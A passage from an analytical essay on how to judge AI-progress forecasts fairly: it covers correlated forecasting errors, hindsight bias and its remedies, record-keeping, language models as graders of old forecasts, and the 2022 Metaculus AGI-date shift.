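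| METR's task length at 80% reliability | 3 to 3.5 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion (leading companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 | $105 billion by August |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was very wrong, but not everyone made the same mistake. The AI Digest's respondents had already predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and the organisers had published an update on the survey that May. Todd then predicted 32% for a date a year later. He may have had reasons for expecting less, but a critic could have asked him at the time why his forecast was lower.

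The programming result is less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, while Todd gives 53%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Todd's figure would mean eight if it comes from a test of the same size, and the experts' forecast of 14% meant about two. That forecast was clearly too low, since 33% was also the experts' median for the end of 2030, but each problem changes the score by almost seven points.

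On METR's measure, Todd says most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. In May, AI had therefore passed only the public's median, with nearly eight months left to pass the others.

Todd's revenue figure agrees with Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). His forecast may prove too high, because the two companies would need to more than double their August revenue by December to reach a combined $225 billion. He says the result could still fall within his interval.

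The largest surprise was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind, a famous problem with a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He calls that forecast "woefully off" because OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though he acknowledges that nobody has formally validated it yet. If the solution stands, his penalty on the logarithmic score is 3.8 bits. It would contradict other forecasts less clearly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that, and we can't tell from the 60% alone how surprised the expert should be.

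Todd thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This rule is a useful suggestion, but he found it after seeing the results, and the range is wide. A fairer test would apply it to the leaders' current predictions.

Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit because many people expected upheaval, but it is usually easy to predict that a large economy will carry on much as before. The lack of large effects is also compatible with the revenue surprise, since even $105 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of the American economy, and some of it comes from abroad.

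### Many misses with one cause

Twenty forecasts that all predicted slower AI progress than occurred are weaker evidence against a forecaster than twenty independent errors would be, because nearly all the questions depend on how fast AI is improving overall.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses a US presidential election to illustrate the problem. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster thinks both candidates are equally likely to win the next election, and has to answer dozens of questions about 2025. If she answers them all as though one candidate is certain to win, she has about a 50% chance of an excellent score, and a better chance of ranking first than a rival who gives honest probabilities. Someone who answers every question as though AI will improve very fast can gain the same advantage.

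Correlation between questions can also make a good forecaster look bad. Suppose someone makes 20 forecasts, and each result is as likely to come in above her median as below it. If the questions are independent, the chance that all 20 results come in above is about one in a million. Now suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each result has a 90% chance of coming in above her median if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each result is still as likely to come in above her median as below it, but the chance that all 20 come in above is now about 6%. Her 20 questions give about as much information on how often she errs in one direction as one and a half independent questions would.

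For the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' gives about 65 to one in the experts' favour, or six bits. That calculation is right if both groups thought the outcomes were independent. If both instead thought that any AI able to win Olympiad gold would certainly have reached the other three scores too, the chance of all four outcomes would equal the chance of the gold medal, and the experts would lead by only 3.7 to one, or 1.9 bits. The right answer is probably somewhere in between, but nobody can calculate it because the forecasters gave no joint probabilities.

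Forecasts in different years are also less independent than they look. The same jump on MATH in the summer of 2022 surprised both Steinhardt's contestants and the tournament's superforecasters, so counting their misses separately would count that jump twice. The superforecasters' first-round forecasts for 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above the score AI had just reached.

### From benchmarks to AGI dates

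Forecasters can agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about AGI, because some, like Marcus, doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Lifland's median was around 2031 when the two compared views in 2025, while Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away.

Suppose Lifland and Erdil both gave an 80% chance to some AI scoring above 90% on a difficult programming test by the end of 2027. Lifland might think such an AI could soon do much of the work of AI research, while Erdil might think it would still lack most of what makes a human employee useful. They would receive the same forecasting score either way, so the result would provide no evidence about whose view of AGI to believe.

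In the survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with views about catastrophic risks by 2100. Those views aren't AGI dates, but here too, accuracy on the resolved questions didn't show whose long-range opinions to trust.

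Measures of practical use should separate Lifland from Erdil better, though the evidence so far is mixed. Revenue has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected, which seems to count against Erdil's view that AI is impressive but not very useful. The lack of any large effect on GDP or employment seems to support him. But Lifland wouldn't necessarily have expected a large effect before AGI, and Erdil could expect strong sales from AI that does only part of a job. Either measure would be a real test only if both men stated in advance what they expected.

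The AGI forecasts are also hard to interpret. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI", a system that could pass several specified tests, was 2060. In a later survey, they gave only a 13% chance that AGI able to cheaply replace human labour, or to transform the economy as much, would exist by 2070. The definitions differ, but Hadshar also found signs of inconsistency. About 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070. Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI.

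LEAP's median expert forecasts AGI by 2050 and its median superforecaster by 2047, but both dates assume that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance of such agreement. Combining the two expert forecasts gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance by about 2057, though this is rough because the two medians may come from different people. A forecaster who moved the AGI date earlier because of the benchmark results would need to explain how those results bear on it.

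### When to correct a method

Repeated underestimates are a good reason for a forecaster to look for a fault in her method, but they don't prove that each forecast was unreasonable when she made it. Todd gives two reasons his early forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also hadn't fully grasped that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%.

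Todd chose a figure between two plausible trends, which was a reasonable response to uncertainty even though the faster trend turned out to be correct. He also misjudged exponential growth, a mistake in reasoning that anyone could have pointed out in 2025. Both made his forecasts too low, so no one could have distinguished them by the results alone. He says he had corrected both by the end of that year and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

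Forecasters have less excuse for an error they repeat after feedback. Hypermind's participants saw AI beat their MMLU forecast in 2022, then set their next forecast too low as well. LEAP's experts may also have less excuse, since they gave their median forecast of 14% on the programming test about three months after the Forecasting Research Institute had reported the earlier underestimates. But LEAP is a different panel from the 2022 tournament, so many of its members would have been learning from other people's mistakes.

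The correction should match the specific error. Raising every forecast would have made the 2025 respondents' SWE-bench forecast worse, and the 2022 climate forecasts even worse. The 2025 respondents' intervals were too narrow for revenue but, if anything, slightly too wide for SWE-bench. Since simple trend extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, it might be sensible to start with the trend and depart from it only for a stated reason.

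Critics can apply this to LEAP's latest forecasts before the result is known. In spring 2026, METR's measure at 80% reliability stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, which implies doubling only about every 39 months after 2026. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. Progress could slow as sharply as the experts' medians suggest, perhaps because chips or money run short, but a critic can already ask the experts why they expect it to.

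## Ways of keeping the result out of the judgment

Telling people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. Fischhoff reaches this conclusion in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, and a mock-jury experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), described in Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight Bias*, supports it. Participants considered whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Among those who didn't know whether a flood had happened, 24% thought precautions were necessary. Among those who knew that one had, 57% found the city negligent. In a third group, who also knew about the flood but were instructed to avoid hindsight bias, 56% did. Reading about the bias and resolving to be fair probably helps a critic of AI forecasters about as little.

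### Explaining how things could have gone differently

Arguing for an outcome that didn't happen works better. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) showed people the designs of scientific experiments. People who also saw the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to recur, than people who only imagined those results. The gap narrowed but did not close when people who had seen the results had to explain how the experiment could have come out the other way. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication with 608 participants, but that replication tested only the bias, not the remedy.

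Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, tried a similar remedy on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a patient's case history and judged the probability of three diagnoses. Some were told the correct diagnosis and asked what they would have thought without knowing it. Part of this group also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be correct. According to a review by Roese and Vohs (2012), giving reasons reduced hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. Roese and Vohs consider the method consistently effective and cite supporting studies from accounting, law and political analysis. However, Arkes and colleagues mention a related remedy that failed to replicate in 1982.

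Suppose AGI arrives in 2034 and a critic is about to condemn the historian who kept his median at 2060. She could first write down how 2034 might have passed without AGI, for example because investors tired of paying for chips or larger models stopped improving. She should use only possibilities that a reader could have raised in 2023.

Listing too many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but those who listed ten showed more than usual. Thinking of ten was hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have gone any other way. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003), people listed four or twelve alternatives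 for a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election. Listing twelve increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. Roese and Vohs recommend listing two or three alternatives at most.

All these experiments measured how likely or surprising a result seemed, so they show only that the remedy reduces hindsight bias. It may not reduce outcome bias. The critic could judge the odds in 2023 fairly and still rate the historian lower for being off by 26 years.

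### Hiding the result

A judge who doesn't know the result can't be influenced by it. In the flood experiment, the people who didn't know were 33 points less likely to say that the city should have acted, while the warning made a difference of one point. (The 33 points are a rough measure, because the groups answered slightly different questions.)

While working on each period of Robert E. Lee's life for his biography, the historian Douglas Freeman tried to avoid learning about later events. Fischhoff admires the idea but points out that it works only if the biographer doesn't already know that Lee surrendered at Appomattox.

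The arrival of AGI would be hard to hide from people judging a forecast, but few people remember the obscure results that forecasters have already tried to predict. An editor could take the written reasons from a 2022 forecast of test scores, remove the names and any later comments, and ask researchers who don't recall the scores to grade them. Because the editor knows the scores, they might unintentionally leave out arguments that now look silly. A second editor who doesn't know the scores could choose the documents instead.

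Hiding the result also has a drawback when a forecaster kept some of her evidence private, because the result may be one of the few clues to how good that evidence was. A judge can reduce this problem by grading the forecast without the result, writing the grade down, and only then learning what happened. If he then changes the grade, everyone can see by how much.

A judge who already knows the result should at least make the judgment soon. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias grows over time, and they suggest that the best time to judge may be a few hours after the event, when emotions have settled but memories are still detailed. They also describe an experiment in which showing a road accident as a computer animation, rather than with text and a diagram, more than doubled the bias. Nobody seems to have tested charts of AI progress, but a smooth curve rising to the day AGI arrived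 might have a similar effect. Reading the original papers in order of publication would take longer but would probably cause less bias.

### Holding forecasters to their process or their results

An organisation that employs forecasters has to decide whether to reward good reasoning or good results. In laboratory experiments, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that holding people accountable for how they made their probability judgments could improve those judgments, while holding them accountable for the results did not.

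By contrast, in a much longer trial, forecasters held accountable for their results were more accurate than those held accountable for their process, and their lead grew over time. Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their process, their results, both or neither. All three accountable groups forecast better than the fourth. Forecasters accountable for process shared their knowledge more usefully, so people who read their explanations became more accurate. Those accountable for both were more accurate than the process-only group and gave better explanations than the results-only group.

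Critics of process accountability say that it excuses elaborate but inaccurate work, because a forecaster can learn to satisfy a checklist without learning anything about the world. The trial gives this criticism some support. A judge who rewarded thoroughness in general would have been impressed by the length of Cotra's report and might have missed how little work had gone into estimating the rate of algorithmic progress. It would have been better to ask which assumptions affected the forecast date most and how much work had gone into each.

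The tournament doesn't show how to treat AGI forecasts, because its participants could learn from questions that resolved within months, and nobody can learn that way from a single arrival decades away. An employer could sensibly judge forecasters by results on next year's revenue and test scores, and by process on AGI itself. Chang and colleagues also measured what makes future forecasts more accurate, not whether verdicts on old forecasts are fair. For example, a company may benefit from paying for results even though some people who miss a bonus reasoned well.

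### What a forecaster should write down

People give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning once they know they were right. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, participants watched a video, predicted which person had had an affair, and then learned whether they were right. Those who learned they were right were more likely to say that they had watched closely and that the evidence had supported their predictions well. They later rated themselves as better judges of people in general.

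People also misremember when they changed their minds. Fessel and colleagues (2009) had people repeatedly estimate the chance of an outcome during a short sequence of events. Afterwards, they remembered how their confidence had risen, but placed each rise earlier than it had happened. If memory works similarly over years, someone who shortened her timeline after GPT-4 came out in March 2023 might sincerely remember having done it in 2022. Mowshowitz complained that forecasters made their 2026 updates months late, and only dated records could show which forecasters did.

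A useful record takes less than a page. The actuary who moved her median from 2060 to 2036 might have written this in 2023:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs for no more than a person's wage |
| Conditions | No war or law that halts AI research |
| Distribution | 10% by 2028, 25% by 2031, 50% by 2036, 75% by 2055, 10% never |
| Best reason for an early date | Larger models have kept improving |
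| Best reason for a late date | Models still can't do jobs that take a person several days |
| What would change the forecast | If the best model of 2026 is barely better than GPT-4, move the median at least five years later |
| Source of the last change | About half new results, half rethinking old arguments |

A full distribution is also more useful for planning than a median. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan with distributions spanning several decades instead of arguing about whether timelines are short or long.

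Recorded definitions help anyone combining forecasts, since Epoch AI warns that averages across different definitions need caution. A forecast's conditions are also easy to lose. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a chronology of published forecasts, lists the 2022 survey of AI researchers under 2059, but the researchers assumed that science would continue without major disruption, so a war that delayed research by ten years would not make them wrong.

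Writing down a reason against her own forecast may help the actuary as well as her judges. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions and had some of them write down reasons before saying how sure they were. People's confidence became more realistic when they wrote a reason against their chosen answer, but not when they wrote only a reason for it.

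Vague expectations are hard to check. One reader, reviewing a 2023 debate between Cotra and Kokotajlo, thought Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive, but couldn't tell exactly what he had expected. The actuary's line about the best model of 2026 has some of the same weakness, because "barely better" could mean many things. She could improve it by naming a test and a score.

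### Eight medians from Oxford

During the December 2025 dispute over what Open Philanthropy had believed, Toby Ord presented the results of an exercise he had run in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people each drew a curve showing their probability of AGI by each date, without seeing anyone else's curve. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord's was one of the three 2034s.

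Yudkowsky had suggested that people at Oxford shared the long timelines he was criticising. The record is good evidence against that, at least for these eight, since only two of them had medians more than 30 years away. It also seems to correct a smaller error. Another person in the discussion remembered Ord's 2017 median as 15 years away, which would be 2032, two years earlier than the curve. (He may have been rounding, or remembering a different conversation.)

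Ord then said that the medians had "held up well". Most of them are close to what many forecasters now expect, but that only compares them with other forecasts. If AGI arrives in 2060, the person who said 2054 will have been closest, and the five who said between 2032 and 2035 will look too early. The only median that has passed is 2024, and whoever gave it has lost about one bit. Ord is still unsure. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), he thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away, which would be later than six of the eight medians.

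The record can't show whether the eight reasoned well, because Ord gave no reasons for any of the dates. He also quoted only the medians from the curves, and he did so in an argument that the record helped him win. Other groups may have old forecasts that nobody wants to quote, so a fair study of opinion in 2017 would need to collect those too.

### Language models as judges

A language model trained only on old text could judge an old forecast without any information about what happened next. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was trained mostly on text written before September 2021, so it should have no information about ChatGPT. Someone could give it a forecast from spring 2022 and research papers from that spring, then ask whether the forecaster's reasons supported the conclusion.

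Later information can still reach the model, a problem called leakage. OpenAI says that GPT-4's training data includes a small amount of material from after its cutoff. A model can also pick up the result from the wording of the question, since the person asking usually knows it. Search can leak later information too, because a page with an old date may contain a later correction.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in a forecasting system that searches the news. To test the system on past questions, the researchers had to stop it from seeing anything published after the forecast date. They call leaks of later information "foreknowledge bias" and estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained one. A single leak can be enough to give away the answer, and a model that reads 50 results would have about a 56% chance of seeing at least one if leaks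 occurred independently. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that figure.

Alur and colleagues also tested the system on live questions, whose results could not leak because they did not exist yet. Judges could likewise have a model grade AGI forecasts now and store the grades until AGI arrives.

Their system forecast about as well as superforecasters on one standard set of questions, but slightly worse than prediction markets on a harder set. Forecasting well doesn't prove that a model can grade someone else's reasoning, and some of the weaknesses they found would matter for a judge. Models tend to hedge towards 50%, so an event that deserves 85% might get 60%. A judge with that habit would tend to find confident forecasters overconfident even when they had good reasons. Answers to the same question also varied from run to run, and averaging many runs worked better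 than having a model read and weigh all the answers, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

AI forecasts involve another trade-off, because the models trained on the least material about recent AI are also older and weaker, and may handle technical arguments poorly. The most capable models have usually been trained on text about ChatGPT and later developments. Telling them to ignore the result is much like instructing the mock jurors, and researchers would have to check whether it works any better. They could give a model the same 2022 forecast several times, with a different invented outcome each time, and see whether its grade for the reasoning changed.

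### A procedure for judging an update

Researchers have tested some of these remedies separately, though apparently never together on AI forecasts. A judge could combine them as follows.

1. Choose which updates to judge without looking at their results, for example by taking every change of more than five years that a group of forecasters made in a given year.
2. Find the original forecast and work out what question the forecaster was answering. Fischhoff observes that many apparent errors turn out to be good solutions to the wrong problem, and the remedy for a badly chosen question is different from the remedy for bad reasoning.
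3. Collect the evidence that was available on that date, for and against, from documents written at the time. If possible, have someone who doesn't know the result do this.
4. Write down two or three ways in which the opposite result could have come about.
5. Compare the size of the update with the strength of the evidence, grade the reasoning, and record the grade with its date.
6. Score the accuracy separately, using the forecaster's own definition and full distribution. If the event hasn't happened, score only the time that has passed.
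7. Change the grade for reasoning only if the result reveals something about evidence that the judge couldn't inspect, or a mistake that was already there. State how large the change is and why.

Having more than one judge would help, but only if they disagree about AI. Fischhoff warns that when organisations set up several independent teams of analysts, the teams often share the same misconceptions. Two judges who expect AGI by 2030 could easily approve the same weak argument.

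Following all seven steps for a single forecast might take days, which is reasonable for a report that guides a foundation's grants but excessive for a stranger's post on X. For the post, finding the original wording and checking its date would be enough to prevent many of the kinds of mistakes newspapers made about *AI 2027*.

### Metaculus in spring 2022

In spring 2022, the median date on Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI" moved roughly a decade earlier within a few months. People still mention this change because AI then improved quickly, so choosing it as an example violates the first step. A fair study would also include times when Metaculus dates moved later, as its date for full AGI did in the year to February 2026.

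The question requires less than most definitions of AGI. A single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reading, and match the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam. It also has to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play, but it doesn't need to be able to do anyone's job.

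Several important systems appeared that spring, and they did not all bear equally on those requirements.

| Date in 2022 | System | What was new | Relevance to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | DeepMind's Chinchilla | A smaller model with more training data beat larger ones | Indirect, through cheaper progress in language |
| 4 April | Google's PaLM | A very large model explained jokes and solved word problems | Strong for reading and mathematics |
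| 6 April | OpenAI's DALL·E 2 | Realistic images from written descriptions | Very little |
| 12 May | DeepMind's Gato | One network played Atari games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm | Strong for the single-system rule, weaker for the game |

A critic could have raised three objections at the time. Chinchilla and PaLM both showed that language models could still improve, so anyone who treated them as wholly separate surprises was partly counting the same evidence twice. Gato looked like the kind of system the question described, but it had learned mainly by imitating recordings of other systems that already played the games well, so it gave little evidence that one system could learn *Montezuma's Revenge* for itself in 100 hours. A forecaster who moved her date because of DALL·E 2's pictures should have explained how they were relevant to passing an exam and learning a video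 game.

The size of the fall was not obviously unreasonable. Suppose the median moved from 2042 to 2032, and the crowd had previously given a 30% chance of the system arriving by 2032. The new median raises that chance to 50%, which requires evidence about 2.3 times as likely if the system arrives by 2032 as if it doesn't. PaLM and Gato could plausibly have provided evidence that strong to someone who hadn't expected them. Someone who had expected models to keep improving after GPT-3 should have moved less.

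The forecasters' own reasoning is much harder to judge. Metaculus doesn't require them to explain their forecasts, and those who do may not be typical. The timing suggests that the new systems caused the fall, but it doesn't show which of them mattered, or whether people were responding to the research or to one another's excitement. Metaculus also gives more weight to recent forecasts when it calculates the median. If newcomers with short timelines arrived in April, the date could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. A researcher would need each forecaster's history to separate those who updated from those who had just joined.

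Nobody can score the date itself until a system meets all four requirements, but later news already makes the fall look wise. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored at about the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics, well above the level the question requires. That result supports the crowd's accuracy on one requirement, but not its reasoning in April 2022, and it has no bearing on *Montezuma's Revenge*.
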